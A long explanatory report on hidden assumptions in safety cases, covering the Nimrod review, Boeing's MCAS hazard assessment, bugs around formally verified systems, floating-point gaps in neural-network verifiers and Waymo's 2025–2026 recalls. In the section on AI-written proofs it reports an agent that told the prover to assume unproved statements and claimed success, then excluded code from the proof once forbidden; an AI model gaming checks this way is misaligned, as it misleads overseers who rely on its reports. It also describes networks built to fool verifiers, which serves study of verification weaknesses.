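In his Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave described military safety cases in general as self-fulfilling prophecies. He warned that when the top box of an argument diagram reads "the system is safe", the argument can be shaped to fit that conclusion. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints years earlier. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

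Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used and recommended that the ministry keep them in a shorter form. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, his review found that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident. That is hard to reconcile with his recommendation unless "use" means misuse.

In the same mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft on the regulator's behalf don't suffer from it too. The question is a good one, but Leveson could reply that the sort of regulation she prefers protects those engineers, because civil aviation rules specify much of the evidence that a manufacturer must produce. Another participant narrowed the scientific disagreement to whether writing the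 safety argument out explicitly makes the bias worse.

The Nimrod case provides little evidence about whether a safety case's argument biases its readers. The argument in BAE's reports can hardly have biased QinetiQ's staff, who had not read them. The belief that the aircraft was safe came from its flying record and predated the safety case. The ministry and the manufacturers had also kept the duct in service from 1969, decades before the rules required a safety case, so the earlier ways of approving the aircraft had not removed the danger either.

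There is little doubt that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject some of the objections to them but accept this one as credible. It is unclear how much worse safety cases are in this respect than the alternatives, and the Nimrod accident provides no comparison.

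### British practice since the review

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to make clear that they are for managing risk, not assuming safety. *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (Toy, 2014) reports that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations in December 2009. The Military Aviation Authority began work as an independent regulator on 1 April 2010 (MAA External Audit Panel). The ministry also gave named individuals, called duty holders, particular responsibility for operating each system safely.

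The new name did not last, and the rules now call the document an Air System Safety Case. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8* covers who owns it, who supports it and who must scrutinise it. The authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as an example in its chapter on common pitfalls.

Despite these reforms, the Military Aviation Authority reported years after the review that its audits had found safety cases still "poorly defined and understood", especially while the ministry was buying new aircraft. It commissioned a study that led to revised rules and the first version of the manual, both due out in draft in January 2019. The authority's current general rule on air safety, *RA1200 Issue 8*, requires a safety case to work alongside a wider safety management system that includes both documented and undocumented practices.

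## Boeing 737 MAX: what the safety assessment assumed about pilots

Boeing assessed the hazard behind two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner and had pilots try it in a simulator, whereas the Nimrod's safety case never properly assessed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had concluded that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault.

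### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG). They tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) is high. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down.

MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could make it move the stabilizer. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

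### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the parts of Boeing's safety analysis that dealt with MCAS. It found that Boeing had rated unwanted activation during normal flight as a "major" hazard, the second of four levels, above "minor" and below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure should be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control, reduce its backup systems or add to the crew's workload.

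The rating relied on four assumptions about pilots:

- They readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- They don't need exceptional skill or strength to do so.
- They act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming the aircraft.
- They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

The relevant procedure was for a runaway stabilizer. The crew hold the control column firmly, turn off the autopilot and automatic throttle, flip two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and then trim by hand with a wheel.

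In the simulator tests, Boeing made the stabilizer move at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. It therefore did not simulate a failed angle-of-attack sensor, which also sets off the stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall) and messages that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ.

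### Where the four seconds came from

The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains the timing behind Boeing's rating. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, commonly split into one second to recognise a failure and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move

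0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

before the pilot responded, which Boeing considered easy to overcome.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights. Under that guidance, test pilots wait before responding to a failure that they know is coming and know how to handle. The JATR found no studies showing that the figures describe airline pilots on ordinary flights. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events they expected. Companies had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use the usual figure without justifying it.

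The three-second reaction time goes back at least to FAA guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The JATR doubted that pilots watch today's more reliable automation as closely. The same doubt applies to safety cases that rely on people to supervise AI systems.

### What the two crews faced

The NTSB took its account of the flights from the preliminary accident reports. The angles in the table are the recorded durations multiplied by 0.27 degrees per second.

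| | Boeing's assessment | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other warnings | None simulated | Stick shaker, speed and altitude disagreements | The same, plus a master caution alert |
| First automatic movement | About 1 degree before the pilot responds | 10 seconds, about 2.7 degrees | 9 seconds, about 2.4 degrees |
| Pilot's response | Within 4 seconds | After the movement had ended | About 12 seconds after the movement began, and only partial |
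| Later movements | No worse than the first | More than 20 | 2 |

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. The stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. After the stabilizer's second automatic movement, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. Once they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly.

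A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several stabilizer movements before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. He turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again, and the crew finished the flight with manual trim. The runaway stabilizer procedure could therefore work, but this crew had not recognised the need for it at once either.

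After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to use that procedure and leave the motor disconnected. The Ethiopian crew moved the cutout switches after the second automatic movement, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. With the motor disconnected, pilots have to turn the trim wheel by hand, and the JATR notes that this gets harder as the aircraft flies faster or gets further out of trim. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer for the last time.

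### How the assumption produced the rating

Boeing's conclusion followed fairly directly from what it assumed:

1. The pilot responds within four seconds, so the stabilizer moves only about one degree.
2. The pilot can hold the nose up with the column alone after such a small movement, and then re-trims.
3. Re-trimming returns the stabilizer to where it started, so a second activation is no worse than the first.
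4. The failure therefore adds to the crew's workload but does not threaten the aircraft, which makes it "major".

The third step fails if pilots re-trim only partly. Suppose each activation moves the stabilizer 2.7 degrees and the pilots reverse half of that. The stabilizer is 1.35 degrees out of position after the first correction, 2.7 after the second and about 4 after the third. The FAA (2020) found that repeated commands could move the stabilizer too far for the crew to compensate with the column.

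Boeing's analysis of sensor failures missed this because it covered only the case engineers considered worst, in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. They had already rated that combination as catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. A false reading from one sensor alone seemed less severe, and they never examined it separately.

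### How the rating affected scrutiny

The hazard rating sets the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing had to show only that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. Aircraft engineers do not normally accept a design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have made relying on one sensor very hard to justify. MCAS did not compare the sensors or limit how far repeated commands could move the stabilizer.

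MCAS was originally for high speeds, but flight tests during development led Boeing to extend it to low speeds. The NTSB reports that after Boeing decided on this change in March 2016, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and the rating stayed the same. But the JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any software version after the one that covered only high speeds. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to revise its safety assessment.

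MCAS got little attention from specialists in human performance. Nobody designed tests to find out whether it suited the people who would have to deal with it. Around early 2016, Boeing removed its description from the draft operating manual for crews. The FAA at first kept the job of reviewing the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

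It isn't clear how much of this was due to the rating. The JATR could not establish how anyone decided which items to bring to the FAA's attention. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, because a military tanker already had a version of it. The JATR also had the impression that Boeing used hazard assessments to document designs it had already settled on. If so, Boeing may have chosen the single sensor before assigning the rating.

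### The defence: Boeing followed accepted guidance

Boeing used the same four assumptions for the flight controls on all its models, and the NTSB agrees that they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The FAA's flight test guide explicitly assumes that a pilot will act immediately to relieve heavy control forces. Earlier aircraft certified this way had an excellent safety record. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

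This defence is strong on the assumption that pilots respond promptly, but much weaker on the missing alarms. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly partly on condition that the aircraft's warnings were designed to minimise crew errors. The regulations also required the analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive, and alerts to be intelligible when several occurred at once. Under Boeing's own instructions for safe design, engineers were to try to eliminate a hazard, or protect against it in the design, before relying on pilots.

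The weakness predated the 737 MAX. In 1996, FAA researchers warned that secondary alerts could make it hard for crews to identify the main failure. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular system.

### Which assumptions were written down

Boeing wrote down its assumption that pilots would re-trim immediately, but the assumption did not hold on either accident flight. Boeing recorded important assumptions of this kind in internal documents and sent the FAA only a summary of the hazard assessment, so FAA reviewers could not challenge an assumption that the summary left out.

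The simulator tests depended on the assumption that the crew would have nothing else to deal with when the stabilizer moved. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed left out this assumption and did not mention the stick shaker or the other alerts. A reviewer who doubted only the assumed four-second response time might have repeated the tests with ordinary airline pilots and still seen quick responses, because the simulator gave them only one problem to solve.

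Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise "continuous" unwanted movement as a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently, stopping when a pilot used the trim switches and starting again five seconds after the pilot let go, so the movement may have looked less like the failure pilots had trained for. The simulator tests could have checked this by letting the fault recur.

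### How reviewers found the gap

All the major reviews came after at least one crash. The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with the flight recordings, then examined what other effects a failed sensor would have had in the cockpit. Boeing could have identified those effects before the aircraft entered service just by tracing the false reading through the systems that used it. The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It asked the FAA to make Boeing, and then other manufacturers, consider every alert that might accompany a failure wherever they assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions and for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

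The JATR spent two weeks reviewing Boeing's certification documents, interviewed staff and used Boeing's engineering simulator. Members noticed that the simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel. They recommended basing pilot response times on scientific studies and making manufacturers justify the time they assume for each failure. They also recommended testing what happens when pilots do not behave as assumed, for example by failing to re-trim, and re-examining every "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response to see whether it could be catastrophic.

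The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audited the certification process. Its first report found that Boeing had not told the FAA the scope and possible safety effects of its changes to MCAS, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). The OIG's second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them.

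### Changes to the aircraft and the rules since 2020

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020, after a review of more than 22 months. MCAS now uses both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and leaves the pilots enough control to hold the nose up. The FAA also set a stricter requirement that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how promptly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. While applying it, Boeing and the FAA found that an extremely unlikely fault in the flight control computers also required a timely response. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the false commands caused by this fault.

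The new test makes safety less dependent on pilots' reaction times, but the reaction-time evidence from this review is disputed. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act at the end of 2020. The act, as quoted in the FAA policy notice *N 8110.120*, requires manufacturers to disclose how certain systems work and how they can fail, including systems that, like MCAS, can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew. According to a second FAA notice, the agency must also assess proposed systems at several points during certification. These duties make it harder for a manufacturer to leave the regulator unaware of a system like MCAS, but disclosing how a system fails does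 not establish how pilots will respond.

The JATR had also urged the FAA to update its main rule on system safety, as an advisory group had recommended in 2001. The FAA proposed an update in *System Safety Assessments* (2022). A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, GAMA (2023), listed topics for recommendations, including assumptions about crews, pilot response times and the choice of representative test pilots. GAMA (2024) describes a method for predicting crew errors in which analysts define their assumptions before they break down the crew's tasks and look for possible mistakes.

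In June 2026 the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open. One concerns the FAA group that brings pilots' operational experience into certification. The other calls for updating the Changed Product Rule, which determines how much of a modified aircraft a manufacturer must reassess. The rule covers the parts that change and the parts that the change affects. Boeing had kept the NG's angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside both categories. The JATR recommended adding a third category for parts that affect the change, which would have included the sensors.

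## Proofs about software and neural networks that leave out the machine

A mathematical proof about a program can cover every input the program could receive, whereas Boeing's simulator sessions could cover only a few of the situations a crew might meet. Another program can check each step of the proof, as Coq does for some timing analyses. In this method, called formal verification, engineers prove that the program meets a specification, given certain assumptions about the operating system, the network, the compiler and the processor.

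### Sixteen bugs around three sets of proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems store copies of the same data on several computers and must keep the copies consistent even when messages are lost. Their developers had written machine-checked proofs that the servers do this correctly. Each system also had a shim layer, a small amount of unproved code that connected the proved part to the network and disk.

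The researchers read the source code and documentation, identified the assumptions each system relied on, and tested them. They built a tool that makes the network and disk misbehave in ways the operating system permits, such as delivering a message twice or leaving a disk write half finished. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
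|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | An IronFleet tool reported any program as verified if the underlying prover crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months without finding a mistake in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another. Developers and users of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs over one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and the proved ones are research prototypes. Still, protocols are known to be hard to implement, so finding no protocol bugs in three proved systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

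Some of the bugs came from stated assumptions that were false. Chapar's proofs relied on a network that delivers each message exactly once, but its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The developers replied that their guarantee holds whenever the communication properties in their model hold, which is true but doesn't help someone who runs the server. A bug in Verdi came from an omitted assumption. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server trying to help it catch up ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function that crashed came from proved code, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

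IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs, saying they had never meant to promise that each request would run only once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the server's check for duplicates, and the altered server still passed verification. Whether or not this counts as a bug, a customer who expected each request to run only once would have been relying on something nobody had proved.

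### Proofs written by AI agents

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls that the proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, run to about 165,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. Donaldson thinks AI models improved sharply in late 2025. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI agents working on another kernel had produced 1.6 million lines of proof. Easier proofs leave fewer bugs in the proved code, so a growing share of the remaining risk lies in what the proofs assume.

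Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean, a proof checker and programming language, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent then ran the program 105 million times on malformed input. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a serious fault in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If a file claims that n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and may read far more data into them.

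In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents also wrote and proved the security software. The prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check, but tests still found defects. For example, in the code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent had swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. When the code was tested against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the connection seemed to work until the first encrypted message, which failed. The agent had proved only that its SSH code was free of errors such as memory overflows. In Jackson's terms, the specification did not entail the requirement that the two computers can talk to each other.

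An agent can also add assumptions to get a proof accepted. In an early attempt, Philipp's agent could not prove some statements, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. The agent later excluded pieces of code from the proof instead.

Proof tools can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The company's engineers combined the two results to make Lean accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The error was not in Lean's core checker. The proof used an option that assumes that compiled code is correct, and Lean lists this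 assumption when a user asks which axioms a proof depends on. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports defects in five solvers, the programs that do much of the reasoning in automatic verification, and in three programs meant to check solvers' answers. One of the five solvers is z3, which IronFleet's tools also use. Philipp therefore accepts a solver's answer only if it comes with a certificate that a separately proved checker approves. At first, the proof covered the checker's decision but not the code that printed the result. In a test, swapping the checker's exit commands produced a version that still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp then extended the proof to cover that code.

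### A dispute over "verified" cryptography

In 2026 the developers of libcrux, a cryptographic library with many verified parts, argued publicly with an outside reviewer about what their proofs covered. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

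In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) had answered an earlier version of the criticism on the developers' behalf. Bhargavan wrote that bugs in such projects had repeatedly appeared in unverified parts, and that nobody had yet found one in libcrux's verified code. One of the bugs was Bhargavan's own, in fallback code for processors that lack a certain instruction. The test machines had the instruction, so they never ran that code.

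Kobeissi's company replied with three errors in the specifications and proofs, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). One is easy to check by hand. To expand a one-bit value x, the encryption standard requires

(3329·x + 1) / 2, rounded down

but the specification adds 1,664 instead of 1. It therefore turns 0 into 832, when the right answer is 0. The program itself follows the standard, so this error did not harm users. But no valid proof could have shown that a correct program matches an incorrect specification. According to Symbolic Software, the mismatch went unnoticed because the default settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, although the documentation listed them as complete. That account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on whom one believes.

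Verification projects do not always find dangerous faults. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, though the work exposed incorrect safety comments and wrong results from some processor-specific operations. Some assumptions also remain when proofs cover more of the machine. *Granite* (2026) extends proofs to the processor's circuits, but these proofs still depend on the correctness of a model of the memory system and another of the outside world.

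### What a neural-network verifier proves

A neural network that labels images can change its answer when someone alters an image very slightly. A neural-network verifier takes an image x\* and a small distance ε, and tries to prove that every image within ε of x\* gets the same label as x\*. This property is called robustness. In a typical test, the images are handwritten digits, and ε allows the brightness of every pixel to change by up to a tenth of the full range.

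The network gives each possible label a score and chooses the highest. Let f(x) stand for the amounts by which the score of x\*'s label exceeds the scores of the other labels. The verifier has to prove:

for every x within ε of x\*, f(x) ≥ 0

This is a statement about an ideal network, which calculates with real numbers of unlimited precision. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it has to round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore state a separate property for the deployed network. They write r(x, E) for all the results that the network can produce from x in the computing environment E. That environment includes the precision, the rounding rule and the order of the calculations, which may vary from run to run. The property becomes:

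for every x within ε of x\* that the machine can represent, and every z in r(x, E), z ≥ 0

A proof of the first property supports a claim about the deployed network only under the added assumption that rounding never changes the label. A safety case that cites the proof without mentioning the hardware omits this assumption.

### The same sum with two answers

With real numbers, the order of addition makes no difference. Floating-point addition is different, as Szász and colleagues show with the number 2⁵³, which is about nine quadrillion. Double precision, a common format, keeps 53 binary digits. From 2⁵³ to 2⁵⁴ it can represent only even whole numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 has to be rounded. Suppose the machine rounds downward:

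| Calculation, from left to right | After the first step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | 2⁵³, because the 1 is lost in rounding | 0 |
| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct answer is 1. The 1 survives only if the two large numbers cancel before the machine adds it.

A neural network adds long lists of numbers at every layer. A graphics processor splits each list among many small units that work at the same time, then combines their partial sums. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and even how many images the network handles at once. A developer who moves a network to a new computer or updates a library may therefore alter its results without changing the network itself.

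### Why a sound verifier can approve an unsafe network

Most verifier designers allow for rounding. A common method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. The verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the ideal result always lies between them, which makes the verifier sound for the ideal network.

Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for the ideal network need not be sound for the deployed one. Suppose part of a network adds 1, 1 and 2⁵³. The verifier adds them in that order and gets 2, then 2⁵³ + 2. Double precision can represent both sums exactly, so the verifier's lower and upper limits both equal 2⁵³ + 2. But a machine that starts with 2⁵³ and rounds downward loses each 1 and ends with 2⁵³, which is outside the verifier's limits. If the label is right only when the sum is greater than 2⁵³, the verifier approves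 a network that gives the wrong label. Running the verifier with more digits would not help, because it would only describe the ideal network more precisely.

The method works if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rule and order as the machine. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the lowest result. They suspect no efficient algorithm exists for the general problem.

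Networks can be built to behave differently on particular hardware. Szász and colleagues used such networks to test eight verifiers in ten set-ups, with 100 images of digits. A verifier passed a test if it did not certify the network as robust on any of the images.

| Verifiers | Change of precision | Change of order, easy | Change of order, medium | Change of order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN BaB, GCP-CROWN | failed | passed | failed | failed |
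| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | failed | passed | passed | failed |

No verifier passed all four tests. The researchers attribute the passes in the medium test to luck, since the verifiers' limits may have been wide enough to include the bad result. The network in the hard test behaved normally in all eight computing environments where the researchers ran it, which makes the verifiers' failures on that test less alarming. The researchers argue that a verifier should still catch it, since nobody can list every order in which a complex machine might do the calculations. The change of precision, however, did alter the networks' labels when the researchers ran them.

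### How much rounding matters in practice

Without an adversary, rounding errors are usually tiny. Single precision, which many networks use, changes a number by at most about one part in 17 million each time it rounds. If a network adds 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100, the rounding errors in that sum come to at most about 0.006, whatever the order of addition. An error of that size cannot change which label wins when the lead is two points.

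This is reassuring for most images, but a verifier's guarantee covers every image within ε, including the one where the lead is smallest. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that violate such guarantees, and it succeeded against two verifiers. Szász and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which changing the order of the calculations was enough to produce misleading inputs.

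Engineers could require a safety margin. If they can prove that rounding never changes a score difference by more than δ, the verifier can check that f(x) ≥ δ instead of f(x) ≥ 0, and the result then also holds for the deployed network. This margin is pessimistic because rounding errors rarely all have the same sign, and a bound that covers many layers may be too large to be useful. The guarantee also depends on the machine using the precision that the engineers assumed.

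Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/1024, so additions are exact in any order as long as the total stays within range. Multiplications still need rounding, but each error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues accept that this makes sound verification possible in practice. However, the developer has to convert the network and check that it is still accurate enough.

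A verifier can also cover the floating-point calculation itself. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) presents GPUPoly, a verifier designed to allow for every rounding mode and order of operations. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of calculations. Szász and colleagues did not test GPUPoly, but say they know of no verifier that is sound when the order varies unpredictably. They also prove that RefineZono's related way of widening the limits does not cover every order. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a more recent attempt to certify what the machine actually computes.

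Developers could also force the machine to use one fixed order, but *TAO* (2025) notes that this takes engineering work and slows the network. Its system instead checks whether a result is close enough to the expected one, using both proven error limits and tighter thresholds based on measurements. Like measured execution times, the measured thresholds may miss the worst case.

### Inputs that are nowhere near the tested ones

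Even if a verifier handled floating-point arithmetic perfectly, its robustness proofs would have a larger gap, because each covers only the small neighbourhood around one chosen image. Szász and colleagues checked 100 such neighbourhoods. A person would hardly notice if a handwritten digit moved two pixels to the left, but the move turns some black pixels white and some white pixels black. The new image is therefore far outside a neighbourhood that allows each pixel to change by only a tenth.

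Real inputs differ from test images in much bigger ways. A car's camera may meet snow on a stop sign or a flooded road, and a hospital may buy a scanner that produces darker images than the one used in testing. A proof about the old images doesn't cover the new ones, however precisely the verifier models the hardware. A robust label can also be wrong. If the network labels a 7 as a 1, a verifier can prove that it gives every nearby image the same wrong label.

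The robustness result specifies the images and the distance it covers. An assumption is left out when someone cites the result in a safety case as evidence that the network will work on the road or in the clinic. That claim also assumes that the inputs there will resemble the tested ones closely enough, which engineers can check only by collecting images from the places where the network will be used.

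## Waymo's robotaxis, 2025 to 2026: school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Its cars constantly meet scenes that differ from any test image. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its cars had passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes, and one had moved off after a police officer told it to stop. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and does not necessarily take cars off the road. Waymo owns all the affected cars and usually fixes them with a software update.

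### Where a driverless car may drive

The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive itself. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, a term from the engineering body SAE International. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving without human help, but only in particular areas or conditions, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

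A safety case for a robotaxi has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside its domain and stays there. If a car drives into a flood, its developer may have included floods in the domain but given the car a poor response to them, or excluded them and failed to keep the car away.

Waymo says it aims to avoid unreasonable risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company reviews its cars' readiness before deploying them, then monitors whether they meet the measures it used to approve them. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises Waymo's later approach. The company defines hazards and acceptance criteria in several layers, treats safety at release as a prediction that driving experience should support or correct, and separately assesses whether its safety argument and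 evidence are credible.

Waymo has published its methods and acceptance criteria but not its full safety case, so outsiders have to infer its assumptions from what went wrong and what it then changed. They usually can't tell whether anyone had written a given assumption down.

A fatal crash in March 2018 involved a simpler gap. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the driving software's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Observing a busy street would have disproved that assumption. The investigators also examined Uber's test procedures, its oversight of the safety driver, its safety culture, and state and federal testing policies, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

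### Five recalls in a year

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Stated defect | Interim limit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drives on while a school bus still has its lights flashing or stop arm out | None | Software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, may slow but not stop for a flooded lane | Stays away from faster roads when and where the flood risk is high | In development when filed |
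| 26E035 | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | May enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed | Restricted freeway driving | Software, 16–29 June 2026, and new operating procedures |
| 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | May enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | No freeway rides | In development when filed |
| 26E087 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | May not keep obeying an officer's hand signal | None reported | Software, mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

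### School buses: a fault with more than one cause

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had very likely already happened.

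Waymo's own monitoring had found an event from the same day, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

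The car had recognised the bus and stopped for it, but a feature that had worked before went wrong because the prediction software around it had changed. For the engineers responsible for that feature, that software was part of the environment. A ROS 2 upgrade can similarly invalidate a timing analysis of unchanged code.

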